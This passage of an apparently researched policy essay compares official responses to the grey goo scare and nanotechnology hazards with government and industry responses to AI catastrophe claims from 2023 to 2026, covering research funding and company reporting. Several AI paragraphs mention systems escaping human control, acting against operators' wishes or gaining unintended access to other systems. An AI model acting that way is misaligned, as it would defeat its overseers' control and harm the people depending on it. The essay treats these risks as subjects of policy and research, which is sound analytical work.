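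The committee's silence on artificial intelligence looks worse now than it did in 2006. The most capable AI systems in 2026 run on chips with parts only a few nanometres across, and governments restrict exports of those chips partly to slow their rivals' progress in AI. Nobody could have foreseen this in detail, but chip makers were already working below 100 nanometres in 2006, and the idea that faster chips would make AI more capable was not unusual. The committee could have covered the subject adequately with a page on what to watch for.

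Referral has merits, since members of Congress can't judge reaction chemistry, and a study gives experts time and produces a document that others can criticise. It fails when the report doesn't settle the question and the people who ordered it don't ask again, as happened here. Outside reviews of the programme continued, but nobody had to return to the six topics.

### Turning to a nearer hazard

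At the 2003 hearing, Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, mentioned both fears "in the realm of science fiction" and "very real issues" with nanosized particles in the same sentence. He told the witnesses that researchers could not simply tell the public "Trust us. It is safe." He was thinking of nuclear power and genetically modified food, two industries that had lost public trust.

Turning attention from grey goo to the toxicity of nanoparticles was the most useful political response to the scare. Workers were already handling nanoparticles, and shoppers were buying sunscreens that contained them. Toxicologists could run experiments, and the results could change a product or a rule. The British academies and the National Research Council did the same, which led to safety research that might otherwise have come later or not at all.

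Peterson accepted that particles needed study, but told the committee that their effects would be modest compared with those of molecular manufacturing. Nick Smith, a Republican member, had another reason to support the research, which he thought would limit the influence of campaigners who blurred real risks with imaginary ones and wanted a moratorium. He was probably right, but officials who fund research partly to calm people down may not welcome bad news from it, which makes it an awkward source of reassurance.

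When officials study a nearer hazard in place of the one originally claimed, the substitution has failed if they start citing that work as their answer to the original claim. An honest official would say, "We are studying particles, and nobody here is studying self-replication."

### Accident or misuse

In June 2004 Drexler himself tried to end the talk of grey goo. He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group concerned with the risks of molecular manufacturing, announced a paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". It argued for desktop factories over free-living replicators. They argued that one such factory could make the parts for another but could not escape.

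Phoenix's group listed five abilities that a runaway machine would have to combine in one tiny package. The table compares these with the abilities of a factory and of a living thing that already has all five.

| Ability | What it means | Desktop factory | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Reaching new raw material | No | Yes |
| Shell | Keeping out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light | Only its casing | Yes |
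| Control | Carrying a full set of building instructions | No, an outside computer supplies them | Yes, in its DNA |
| Metabolism | Turning whatever is nearby into usable ingredients | No, it needs prepared chemicals | Yes, for certain foods |
| Fabrication | Building the copy | Yes | Yes |

A factory with only the last of these would have no way to spread in the wild. Engineers would have to add the other four on purpose, which would be difficult and of no use to a manufacturer. So Phoenix and Drexler thought an accidental catastrophe unlikely, although physically possible.

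The danger they took more seriously also comes from repeated doubling. If each factory could build another in a day, one factory would become more than a billion in 30 days, given enough power and chemicals, without any machine being out of control. The owner could then produce weapons faster than rivals could respond. Peterson had told Congress a year earlier that deliberate abuse was the most serious risk. She described very rapid production of ordinary weapons, mass surveillance with tiny sensors, and new weapons that would act like "smart" chemical ones.

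Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that grey goo had become an "obsolete distraction" from what people might choose to do with the technology in a competitive world. He regretted the catchy name, and thought fewer people would have taken notice if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He had an obvious motive for changing the subject, because the phrase had hurt his proposal for years. His argument about incentives also overlooks people who act without a commercial reason, as plenty of computer virus writers have. Somebody could build a replicator out of malice or curiosity. But a replicator built out of malice would be a case of misuse, which supports his larger point about what people might choose to do with the technology.

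Newspapers struggled to convey both parts of the message. Drexler complained that one Australian paper had him saying there was nothing to fear and then, two sentences later, that powerful weapons were a far more serious danger. Governments largely ignored the warning about weapons. The British academies reported seven weeks after the announcement and told regulators not to worry about self-replicating machines. Two years later, the National Research Council's committee did not take up defensive technologies, the topic on Congress's list closest to Drexler's concern about weapons.

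### Was the dismissal justified?

Officials who dismissed grey goo have a strong scientific case. Nobody had built a self-sufficient machine of gears and arms that could copy itself at any size, let alone one smaller than a cell. Bacteria have had more than three billion years to evolve into something that eats everything, but shortages of energy and nutrients have always limited them. Freitas's calculation suggested that there would be warning even if such machines worked. Ignoring the matter in 2004 has so far done officials no harm.

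The conclusion was correct, but the reasoning behind it was not sound. Boehlert gave no reasons, and Smalley's addressed the wrong design. The evidence was also about mechanical devices, while Drexler's warning covered anything that copies itself and that living things can't eat or fight off. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and few predators could digest them. A mirror microbe that lived on sunlight would be close to the inedible foliage Drexler described.

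Nobody has made a mirror cell, and the scientists who warned against making one thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. The group published a long technical report explaining its reasons and asked colleagues not to go further. Officials were right to give mechanical grey goo a low priority, but they were too quick to treat self-copying hazards in general as fiction.

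Nordmann, who had drafted the European report on convergence, objected to this kind of speculation on other grounds. In "If and Then", a 2007 article in *NanoEthics*, he described how ethicists would start with an "if", such as machines that extend human life indefinitely, and move on to a "then", the moral problems that would follow. By the end of the argument they had stopped treating the "if" as hypothetical, and readers were worrying about an imagined future as though it were on its way. He regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource, and thought speculation about immortality or perfect brain implants diverted it from technologies that were already changing people's lives.

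The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal in 2008. She argued that ethicists can't know which scenarios deserve attention until they have thought about some of the unlikely ones, and that a rule against speculation could waste effort too, by leaving people unprepared. A small chance of a very large harm may matter more than a near-certain small one. Taken alone, this reasoning would let anyone draw attention away from a real problem by inventing a large enough disaster. Someone has to put a rough limit on the disaster's probability first, so the argument still depends on the "if".

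Nordmann's complaint is therefore a good reason to test whether a claim is feasible. The ethicists he criticized discussed consequences without first checking feasibility, and most officials offered reassurance without checking it either. Half a dozen chemists could have studied the question for a few months without taking any toxicologists away from the laboratory. Nordmann was right about ethicists' time, but his argument doesn't excuse a government from answering a factual question that takes so little work.

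The charge that nobody was left responsible is harder to answer. Critics at The New Atlantis wrote in 2004 that people could not dismiss Drexler's ideas merely because they were frightening, as Smalley had seemed to do when he accused Drexler of scaring children. They added that anyone who thought the ideas were fantasies should have welcomed a chance to disprove them. After 2006 no American office was responsible for noticing if the facts changed. Defenders can reply that there was nothing to watch, and that a permanent office for grey goo would have had a strong incentive to exaggerate the threat to protect its budget.

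That is a fair objection to a new office, but the job didn't need one. One named official could have read the literature every year and written a two-page note, with a short list of developments that would call for a new study. A machine that made a working copy of itself from unprepared material would have been an obvious item on that list. This would have taken a few days a year. The third criticism seems the most serious because it holds even if grey goo is impossible. Officials in 2006 didn't know whether it was, and they assigned nobody to find out.

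### Official answers on AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments at first took claims of an AI catastrophe more seriously than they had ever taken grey goo. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had said a week earlier that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. The signatories did not estimate how likely any of this was, and the British hosts referred that question to Bengio's scientific review and to their new safety institute.

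Industry's attitude probably explains much of the difference. The nanotechnology trade group had lobbied against a study of molecular manufacturing. But in May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It was much easier for a minister to take the claim seriously when the companies agreed with it.

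By 2025 attention had shifted to nearer hazards. That February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and the American institute's new remit directed it towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks. Focusing on these hazards instead of loss of control is easier to justify than focusing on nanoparticles instead of grey goo was, because a system that escaped control might do its damage through the same cyber-attacks or pathogens. But testing whether a model can write malicious code doesn't show whether it would do so against its operators' wishes.

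The American position then changed several times within three months. On 14 September 2026 Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, but he gave no reasoning that others could check. Fifteen days later he and the heads of six companies agreed on a safety pact. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies also promised to protect against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

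The pact has no counterpart in the grey goo story. Officials left the danger to the companies that might cause it, without denying it or studying it themselves. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News noted in November that his administration had not said how it would check on them. Such a pact can start quickly and draws on people who know the systems well, but a company that finds a serious problem must decide for itself whether to admit it. The first firm dates came only in December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies must hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

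In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. The group has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", as Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. After its first meeting it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the group has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

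The same meeting, on 15 October, produced the closest American parallel to the 2003 study. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the group commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The first two are nearer-term hazards. The third could include whether people will be able to control much more capable systems, but it could also mean only who is liable when a product goes wrong.

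Trump's own remarks that November were about regulation, and he didn't return to the question of whether the danger was real. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The change of tone is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about the risk, because a president can accept some safeguards without believing in a catastrophe. The directors of Britain's AISI, by contrast, addressed the danger itself in their letter to the prime minister on 30 November.

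The council that will write the American report also served as the advisory panel required by the nanotechnology Act. President Bush gave it that role in 2004, with a duty to assess whether the nanotechnology programme was dealing adequately with social and ethical concerns. The council advises the president, who appoints its members, so it is less independent than the National Research Council. It will also have less public evidence to draw on because, according to ABC News, CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. The task force has 120 days to finish its work, until mid-February 2027.

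When the report appears, readers should turn first to the chapter on the third area. A useful chapter would state the claim about loss of control in terms that both Bengio and his critics would accept, explain how likely the council thinks it is and why, and name the test results that would change the council's view. If the chapter covers only audits and liability, the council will have done what the National Research Council's committee did in 2006, and Congress should ask the council to try again.

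## Paying for research on hazards and social effects

After officials shifted the debate from grey goo to nanoparticles, they had to find out how dangerous nanoparticles were. Governments funded two kinds of research alongside the main programme. Environmental, health and safety (EHS) research covers questions such as how nanoparticles reach the lungs, what they do there and how to measure them in factory air. Research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) covers questions such as who would benefit from a technology and what the public thinks of it. The term comes from the Human Genome Project, whose American funders set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their budgets for ELSI research. The NNI never set a fixed share for either kind of research.

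### What the United States spent on hazards

US agencies put $34.8 million into environmental, health and safety (EHS) research in 2005, according to *Settling into the midstream* (Bosso, 2016), a review of nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology. The figures below for 2007 to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service (2015). The last three rows come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) and use a newer category, "responsible development", so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier figures.

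| Fiscal year | EHS research ($ million) | NNI total ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 34.8 | 1,200 | 2.9% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 1,424 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 1,554 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 74.5 | 1,702 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 1,913 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 88.0 | 1,847 | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 109.9 | 1,857 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550 | 7.4% |
| 2014 | 102.1 | 1,574 | 6.5% |
| 2015 (estimate) | 98.9 | 1,488 | 6.6% |
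| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2,122 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1,449 | 1.1% |

From 2007 to 2015 the agencies spent about $795 million on EHS research, or 5.3 per cent of the NNI total. The share peaked in 2013 largely because the Pentagon's nanotechnology spending fell by $256 million, which shrank the total. EHS spending rose by only $5 million that year.

The totals also depend on what agencies chose to count. In a strategy published in February 2008, the NNI's working group on health and environmental effects listed 246 relevant projects from 2006, worth $68 million, while the annual budget report had listed only 130. Most of the difference was work on measuring instruments and on medical uses of nanoparticles. *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research* (Schmidt, 2009) quotes Mark Wiesner, an environmental engineer at Duke University,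 as saying that the list "overstates the true level of effort". Officials replied that they had counted only the safety-testing part of each medical project. That is reasonable accounting, since nobody can sell a drug without such tests, but toxicity tests on a single cancer treatment are of little use to factory inspectors.

Spending on responsible development stayed at about $50 million a year from 2022 to 2025. President Trump's budget request for 2026 would cut NNI funding by about a third and funding for responsible development by more than two-thirds. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards, would get nothing for nanotechnology, down from $8 million in 2025. Congress sets the final amounts, but the request shows how easily a government can drop this research once public alarm has faded.

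### The quarrel over the federal strategy

The NNI asked the National Research Council to review the 2008 strategy. The council's *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2009) called for a new national plan. Its chapter *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy* describes the defects in the 2008 strategy that led to this recommendation.

The strategy divided the subject into five areas, including human health and exposure, and listed five research needs in each. But it did not state these needs as goals or provide a way to tell whether they had been met. The working group had not estimated what the research would cost or made any person or agency answerable for the results. It had also called better ways of measuring particles' surface area critical, yet it put off that work for ten years.

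Witnesses from labor and industry, who seldom agree, made much the same complaint about the strategy. A hygienist from the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, described it as agency projects "cobbled together to look like a strategy". A manager from the chemical company DuPont asked who would carry it out and who had the authority to change it.

The NNI responded quickly because someone had leaked the review in December 2008. In the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), officials objected that the document under review was never meant to be a strategic plan, and that by law each agency controls its own budget. They also listed public meetings and comment periods to rebut the charge that they had worked in a "federal vacuum", and they had a point about the meetings. On accountability, they replied that the White House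 science director was responsible for all federal research, which in practice left nobody responsible for this part of it. According to Schmidt, the council corrected some technical errors and kept its conclusions.

Sally Tinkle, of the federal institute for environmental health, told Schmidt that agencies had no money specifically for nanotoxicology and had to find it in flat budgets. But the working group also chose to protect basic research, writing in its strategy that gaps in the research regulators needed should not be filled "at the cost of broad-based fundamental research". The Environmental Defense Fund's *NNI's new strategy* blamed a conflict of interest, since the NNI was supposed both to promote nanotechnology and to oversee research on its risks, and the working group's statement is good evidence for that charge.

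A 136-page replacement strategy appeared on 20 October 2011, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NNI Releases 2011 EHS Research Strategy* (2011). The agencies had held workshops and used the reviews of the earlier version, and this time they set out a vision and assessed the state of the science. A White House fact sheet explains that they also added computer modelling and ELSI research. The new document was much better, but the agencies still controlled the money. The website InterNano counted 14 current projects on human exposure, costing $3.3 million, a small part of the roughly $88 million that agencies spent on EHS research in 2011. This was a serious gap, because a toxic particle is a risk only if people come into contact with it. In 2012 a second National Research Council committee was still asking the government to separate managing risk research from promoting the technology.

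In 2023, agencies were updating the 2011 strategy, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2024 Budget* (2024).

### Britain's missing research centre

Britain got better advice earlier but spent much less. In their 2004 study, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering asked for a research centre formed from several existing institutions to study how toxic manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes were and how long they lasted in the environment. They estimated that it would cost £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

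Ministers rejected the centre in February 2005. They set up a coordinating group and left scientists to apply to the research councils in the usual way. In March 2007, a review by the Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior scientific advisers, found that the government had spent about £3 million in five years on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, an average of £600,000 a year. This was roughly a tenth of what the academies had asked for. Over a similar period, ministers had committed £90 million to helping companies turn very small technologies into products.

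The usual way of awarding grants suits this kind of research badly. Reviewers reward new ideas, but a regulator may need someone to run the same test on 20 materials and publish all the results, including the uninteresting ones. The academies' centre could have hired people to do this routine work. Andrew Maynard, a physicist who advised a Washington project on nanotechnology, made a similar complaint about the American programme, telling Schmidt that the projects followed scientists' interests rather than the needs of companies and regulators.

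### Twelve years to test a warning

Carbon nanotubes are the best-documented hazard. They are hollow carbon fibres, some only a few nanometres wide but thousands of times as long. They are stiff and durable, like asbestos, and at least one scientist pointed out the resemblance in 1992, a year after the paper that made nanotubes famous. The British academies urged particular caution about them in 2004. By then toxicologists had put nanotubes into the lungs of rats and mice and seen inflammation and scarring, but the nanotubes clumped together, which made the results hard to interpret.

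In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere ran a clearer experiment. They injected long, short or tangled nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, and used long and short asbestos fibres as a check. The lining of the abdomen resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes a cancer called mesothelioma. Within a week the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and lesions much like those from long asbestos, while the short and tangled nanotubes had little effect.

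Since all the nanotubes were made of carbon, this suggested that shape was the cause. The body's scavenger cells can swallow a short fibre, but not one longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres. Cells that repeatedly fail to swallow a long fibre release chemicals that inflame the tissue around them.

Günter Oberdörster, a toxicologist at the University of Rochester, told Schmidt, however, that the asbestos-like effects had appeared only in rodents injected with very high doses. Workers would be more likely to inhale nanotubes. The head of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the trade group that had opposed the study of molecular manufacturing, added that unprotected workers had mined millions of tonnes of asbestos, while people handled nanotubes in well-run laboratories. Both objections were fair in 2009. Inhalation experiments on animals could address the objection about injection, but a proper cancer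 study in rats takes two years of exposure, plus time for planning and analysis.

In 2013 NIOSH recommended a limit of one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of workplace air, based mainly on scarring in animals' lungs. The next year the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one long, stiff type as possibly carcinogenic to humans and said there was too little evidence to judge the rest. In 2016, 12 years after the academies' warning, Japanese researchers reported that rats that breathed this type for two years developed lung cancer. Asbestos cancers usually appear decades after exposure, so the lack of known human cases from nanotubes is only modestly reassuring.

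More broadly, this research found that small size alone doesn't make a material dangerous. The danger depends on the particles' shape, chemistry and solubility, and on the dose. Size sometimes matters too. In 2011 NIOSH recommended an exposure limit for very fine titanium dioxide, a white pigment, that was eight times stricter than its limit for larger particles. Bosso suggests that it may make little sense to regulate "nano" as such. The finding is useful, though awkward for a programme organised around a range of sizes.

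### Two centres for nanotechnology in society

In 2005 the National Science Foundation chose two universities to lead its ELSI research. Arizona State University received $6.2 million over five years and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million. These awards and smaller ones to Harvard and the University of South Carolina came to about $14 million. The foundation renewed the centres at both lead universities in 2010, and the second awards ran out around 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials treated the network as meeting the 2003 Act's requirement for an "American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center", although no other agency took part.

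The two centres together cost about $2.2 million a year in their first five years. The NNI's budget line for education and social questions was $37 million to $39 million a year from 2007 to 2009, so most of it went elsewhere, much of it to teaching and museum exhibits. From 2013 officials filed social research under "foundational research", and the published totals did not show how much they spent on it.

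People supported funding this research for different reasons. Bosso found that writers in the early 2000s repeatedly cited genetically modified food, which they saw as a useful technology ruined by public suspicion. They wanted to educate people early. Others wanted to give the public some influence over research, which is a different aim and can produce answers the sponsor won't like.

The Santa Barbara centre studied nanotechnology from outside the field. The historian McCray studied its origins, others compared innovation policy in China and the United States, and a third group studied how people judge risk. In early 2007 this third group and colleagues from Cardiff University held four workshops on nanotechnology for energy and health, two in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. Participants in both countries talked more about benefits than risks, and were keener on energy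 uses than health uses. They worried more about whether companies and governments would behave well than about the particles.

The Arizona centre, led by the political scientist David Guston, tried to influence the field as well as study it. Its approach was anticipatory governance, which means building foresight, public engagement and social research into a technology programme while the programme is still new. This responds to a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have built factories and customers depend on the product. Guston wanted researchers, officials and the public to practise thinking through several possible futures, so that they would respond sooner when one of them began to happen. He didn't claim that anyone could predict the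 harm.

### Citizens and social scientists

In March 2008 the Arizona centre held the National Citizens' Technology Forum on human enhancement, which the convergence report had promoted six years earlier. The organisers chose 74 people at six sites, from New Hampshire to California, and gave them background reading. Each group met for a weekend, questioned experts in online sessions with the other groups, and met again for a final weekend to write its own report.

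The groups generally preferred using the technologies to treat illness rather than to improve healthy people. They wanted government to monitor safety and worried that only the rich could afford enhancements. By the end they were less confident that the benefits would outweigh the risks, whereas sponsors often expect people who learn more about a technology to like it more. Seventy-four volunteers can't represent a country, and no agency had promised to respond to them.

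In the same year, a British funder paid for a smaller exercise to help it decide what research to support. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council planned to fund nanotechnology for health care and was considering six possible uses. At workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, 44 people discussed and ranked these uses. They liked tools for preventing illness or catching it early, and were warier of devices that would take decisions out of patients' hands. The council used their ranking, along with advice from scientists and doctors, to decide what its call for proposals would cover.

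The Arizona centre also put social scientists and humanities scholars into laboratories. Erik Fisher had tried this at the University of Colorado, where he spent much of three years with engineers working on nanotechnology. From 2009 he ran a larger project that sent doctoral students to about 20 laboratories in several countries, usually for 12 weeks each. The visitor met regularly with a scientist to discuss a current decision, asking each time what opportunity or problem had come up, what the scientist was taking into account, what else the scientist could do, and what might follow. The visitor didn't tell anyone what to do, but Fisher expected that scientists who had to explain a routine choice aloud would sometimes notice another option.

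### Did any of it change research?

Some decisions did change. Fisher and the scientists he worked with reported new ideas for making nanoparticles, altered experimental set-ups, and safer handling and disposal of materials. The British council changed a funding call. In EHS research, NIOSH's nanotube exposure limit gave companies a figure to use when designing their ventilation. Clayton Teague told Schmidt that agencies were using the disputed 2008 strategy to write calls for research, but he ran the NNI's coordination office and so was not a neutral source.

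These changes are small compared with the programme. Nobody has shown that a US agency cancelled or redirected a major line of nanotechnology research because of an ELSI centre's findings. Most of the evidence from the laboratories also comes from participants, and scientists may overstate the benefits of weekly questions from a friendly visitor. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing those laboratories with similar ones that had no visitor. Fisher's project paired laboratories for comparison, but it was too small to settle the question.

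Critics argued that the exercise was for show. When France held a national debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, protesters from Grenoble shouted down several meetings. They said that taking part meant accepting nanotechnology, since the government had already spent the money and built the laboratories. They were right about the order of events, which was the same in the United States, where the NNI was more than four years old when the two centres opened. Neither centre had any power over the NNI's budget.

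Guston and his colleagues replied that they had never promised a veto. They wanted to train people, test methods and get scientists used to the questions, building a capacity that would outlast one technology. This aim is reasonable, and some of their students now work on AI and gene editing, but it is also convenient because it is very hard to fail. Bosso concluded that new nanomaterials were still reaching the market under laws written about 40 years earlier, and that fundamental reform was unlikely without a crisis. If anticipation had worked as its supporters hoped, it would have brought some of that reform before a crisis.

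The British funding call is the best guide for designing such an exercise. The public's advice had an effect there because the council sought it before making a decision that was within its power. The American forum was more ambitious and better designed as research, but it did not address its conclusions to anyone in particular.

### What AI safety institutes pay for

AISI, the UK institute, has the best-documented grants among the AI bodies. Its three main programmes cover quite different risks.

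| Programme | Money | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | About £27 million for 60 projects | Making advanced AI act as people intend and stay under human control |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Cyber-attacks, misuse, stronger safeguards, and failures in finance, health care and energy |
| Systemic Safety Grants | About £4 million for 20 projects | How AI affects infrastructure and society |

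New partners have nearly doubled the Alignment Project's original funds, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first grants in February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before outside experts reviewed them. Canada's safety institute joined the project, and its research programme funded the work of four Canadian researchers, according to Amii (2026), an institute in Alberta.

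The projects vary considerably, but these three all address loss of control, the field's original fear. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could steer AI systems, including what a system should be made to forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

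OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. Companies that build AI systems have an interest in the results of research on controlling them. They should still pay for some of it, since they create the risk and ministers would probably not have provided the full amount. AISI could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing which funder paid for each grant and keeping companies out of decisions about which projects to fund.

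The other two programmes are closer to EHS and ELSI research. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes the systemic grants as a way to make society more resilient by studying how AI interacts with markets, hospitals and power supplies. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, puts the limit at £200,000 a project. That pays for one or two researchers for a year or two.

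AISI's published grants for alignment total nearly seven times those for systemic risks. Nanotechnology funders did the opposite, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on research into particles and almost nothing on the original fear. AISI's choice is easier to defend, because the problem its directors described to the prime minister is still unsolved and few other public bodies pay for research on it. Regulators and research councils already study fraud, bias and privacy, though not always well.

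Even so, £4 million looks too small. The nanotube case took so long partly because scientists knew far more about what the fibres did to mice than about how much workers inhaled. AI researchers could similarly be able to describe a model's dangerous abilities in detail without knowing how hospitals, banks and power companies use it, or how often it fails there. They also have less time, because the AI model being studied will probably be obsolete by the end of a two-year grant, whereas rats can breathe the same type of nanotube for two years. This is less of a problem for theoretical work such as the Stanford project than for a study of one model's behaviour in one hospital.

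A larger systemic programme could pay teams to follow the same hospitals or banks for several years and repeat their measurements each time a new model comes out. The teams would need records of how people use the models and what goes wrong, but most of those belong to companies.

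## Getting safety data from companies and writing rules

In the mid-2000s, manufacturers knew which nanomaterials were on sale, in what quantities, and how workers handled them, but regulators mostly did not. Britain and the United States began by asking companies to volunteer this information. Few companies responded, and binding requirements came between eight and sixteen years after the first official warning. AI safety institutes also depend on companies for access to unreleased models and for reports of what has gone wrong with them.

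### Two voluntary schemes

In September 2006 Britain's environment department, Defra, opened a two-year Voluntary Reporting Scheme. The scheme asked companies and university researchers about the physical and toxicological properties of the nanoscale materials they worked with, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. Defra (2009) explained that officials had too little evidence about the risks to tell how far existing rules covered them. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) had proposed a research centre, which ministers turned down. They replied that the scheme could usefully supplement directed research but not replace it.

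By April 2007 Defra had received six submissions, four from industry and two from universities, and it expected more soon (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Thirteen months later the total was nine, with none in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). It had reached 11 by December 2008. Earlier, 37 organisations had replied to Defra's consultation on the scheme's design, more than three times as many as took part. Nobody could reliably calculate what share of the British organisations handling nanomaterials took part, because there was no reliable count of them.

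The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did more to recruit companies for its voluntary scheme, contacting more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by telephone or in person. It held its first public meeting on the scheme in June 2005 and launched it as the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. In the basic part, companies had six months to send whatever they already knew about each material's properties, hazards, uses, workplace exposure and safety precautions. EPA supplied an optional form for this. In the in-depth part, companies would help plan and pay for new tests.

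By the July deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported 91 materials, and by 8 December 2008, 29 had reported 123. To find gaps, EPA compared the submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products that advertised nanotechnology. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the figures needed to calculate how much the submissions covered.

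| Measure | Reported | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and associations, compared with those EPA approached | 29 | More than 161 | Under 18% |
| Chemicals probably on sale in nanoscale form | 28 | 91 | 31% |
| The same chemicals, counting only reports of commercial production | 15 | 91 | 16% |
| Separate nanoscale materials probably on sale | Not given | Not given | About 10% |
| Companies that agreed to new tests | 4 | More than 150 | Under 3% |

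The rates for chemicals and materials differ because one chemical can come in many forms. EPA counted titanium dioxide particles of 10 and 20 nanometres as two materials but one chemical. The lower rate, for materials, is more useful for judging safety because two sizes of the same chemical can behave differently in the lungs.

The totals are rough. The catalogue included foreign suppliers and materials made only for research, so EPA treated a chemical as commercial if the catalogue listed at least five forms of it. The totals leave out carbon nanotubes, one of the most worrying materials, because American law treated them as new chemicals. Many products also don't advertise that they contain nanomaterials. Still, even if EPA overestimated the number of materials on sale fivefold, the scheme would have covered only half of them.

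The submissions also lacked much of the data regulators most needed. Most companies described what a material was, what it was for and how they handled it, but very few sent toxicity studies or evidence of what happened to the material in the environment. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) presented the results as an admission of failure. EPA said the programme "can be considered successful" because in under a year it had learned things it would not otherwise have known. EPA could say this because nobody had set a target; its advisory committee had named the participation rate as a measure of success in 2005 but had not suggested a figure.

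### Compulsory reporting

France made reporting mandatory. Under an environmental law of 2010 and a decree of 2012, it opened a national register called R-Nano in January 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanoscale substance in a year must declare what it is, how much they handled, what it is used for and which businesses they supplied. The fine for not declaring is up to €3,000, plus up to €300 for each day of delay.

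In the first year, more than 600 French organisations filed about 3,400 declarations, covering roughly 500,000 tonnes of material. Declarations passed 10,000 in the second year as more distributors joined. A substance can be declared several times as it passes between companies, so these totals cannot be compared directly with the 123 materials in the American scheme. A fair comparison is the number of organisations, which was more than 20 times higher in France than in the United States, despite France's much smaller economy.

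Most of the tonnage was carbon black and silica, which factories had used for decades. This was useful to know because public debate had concentrated on exotic materials such as nanotubes. But regulators learn much more from the register about where materials go than about whether they are safe, because companies do not have to run new toxicity tests for it. A small fine can get companies to file declarations without ensuring that they fill them in carefully. In 2020 ANSES, the French agency that manages the register, found that many declarations were incomplete or too vague about properties and uses.

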